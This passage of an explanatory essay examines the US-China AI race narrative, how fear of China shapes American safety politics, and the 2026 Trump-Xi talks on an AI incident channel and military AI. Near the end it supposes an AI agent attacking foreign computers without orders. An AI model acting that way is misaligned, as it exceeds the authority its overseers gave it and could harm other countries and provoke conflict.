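The industry also disagreed about what the race required. Some American chip companies lobbied hard against export controls because they wanted to sell to China. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he did not think it mattered who "gets there first". Nvidia could make more money if Washington agreed with him, while OpenAI could benefit if Washington feared losing the race.

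The researchers have their own commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of another work. Hashim edits Transformer. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that the article describes as shaping Biden's policy. The article discloses this, and its criticism of organisations that share Transformer's funder does not obviously suggest bias in their favour.

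Rendall and colleagues compare AI companies with groups that exaggerated foreign threats in the past because they had special access to information and would benefit from a more competitive policy. The comparison is a good reason to check what the companies say about China. But companies that would benefit from a claim can still be right, so checking it requires evidence from China.

### How talk of a race could start one

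Even if China is not racing for superintelligence now, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. This could happen if rivals treat the talk as a sign of hostile intent, if governments come to see safety rules as surrender, or if scientists in the two countries stop working together. Triolo thinks the race had already become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" by 2025.

In 2017 China published an industrial plan that Americans saw as a bid for dominance, and the United States eventually restricted chip exports. China responded by restricting exports of critical minerals and putting more effort into its own chips. Each government could then point to the other's actions as proof of hostile intent.

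But China was reacting mainly to export controls, which would have hurt its companies whatever American officials said about AGI. It responded by trying to become self-sufficient in chips rather than announcing a race to superintelligence. Triolo wrote in 2025 that officials in Beijing certainly knew about the decisive advantage argument but had probably not thought through its implications. There is little evidence so far that American talk has changed China's aims for AI itself.

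There is much better evidence that fear of China affects how American politicians talk about safety. Vice President Vance worried that if the United States paused to make AI safer, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI in a range of systems, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means AI that does not quite do what people want.

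Homeland Security News Wire gives similar examples from Congress and industry. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that the country should not regulate AI while China was catching up, and advertisements for the ban warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Fear of China makes it easier to argue against safety rules, but such arguments do not always succeed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

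Contacts between the two countries have also suffered. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on a trade blacklist, and the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. In 2025 Chinese authorities told leading figures in AI to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scholars to a panel on the dangers of AI in 2026, allies of the American technology industry criticised him.

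These losses matter because some of the people who stopped meeting could have compared ways of testing and controlling AI. Belief in a single winner is not the only cause, since both governments also worry about ordinary spying and would probably have restricted some contacts even if they expected AI to spread as slowly as electricity. Nobody has shown how much of the decline comes from talk of a race.

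### The push to slow down in 2026

In 2026 some of the people building AI began to argue publicly for a slower pace. Employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July, and Amodei's essay followed in September. Amodei had already warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review.

The White House also reached an accord with leading AI companies in September. It is voluntary, so a company that believed it was about to lose the race could ignore it.

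That month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. So the two governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but not necessarily the risks of machines far more intelligent than people.

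On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be useful whether or not China is racing.

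The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, noted that the two countries still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

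The most concrete result was the unwritten understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The first condition seems to cover every military decision and the second only major ones, so the two governments could disagree about whether a swarm of small drones may choose its own targets. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human order can look exactly like one that does not.

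None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. They resemble the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made it easier to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it did not stop either side from building more weapons. An incident channel could be especially useful if an AI agent attacked foreign computers without orders, since the targeted government might otherwise assume that its rival had ordered the attack.

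The talks might still make it easier to agree later to slow down, because officials could learn how the other side thinks and whether it keeps small promises. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times on 2 December, found little evidence so far that China wants to manage AI jointly with the United States. Xi's public appeals for coordination are easy to make, and a better test of either country's willingness to cooperate would be whether it lets foreign experts examine its strongest models.
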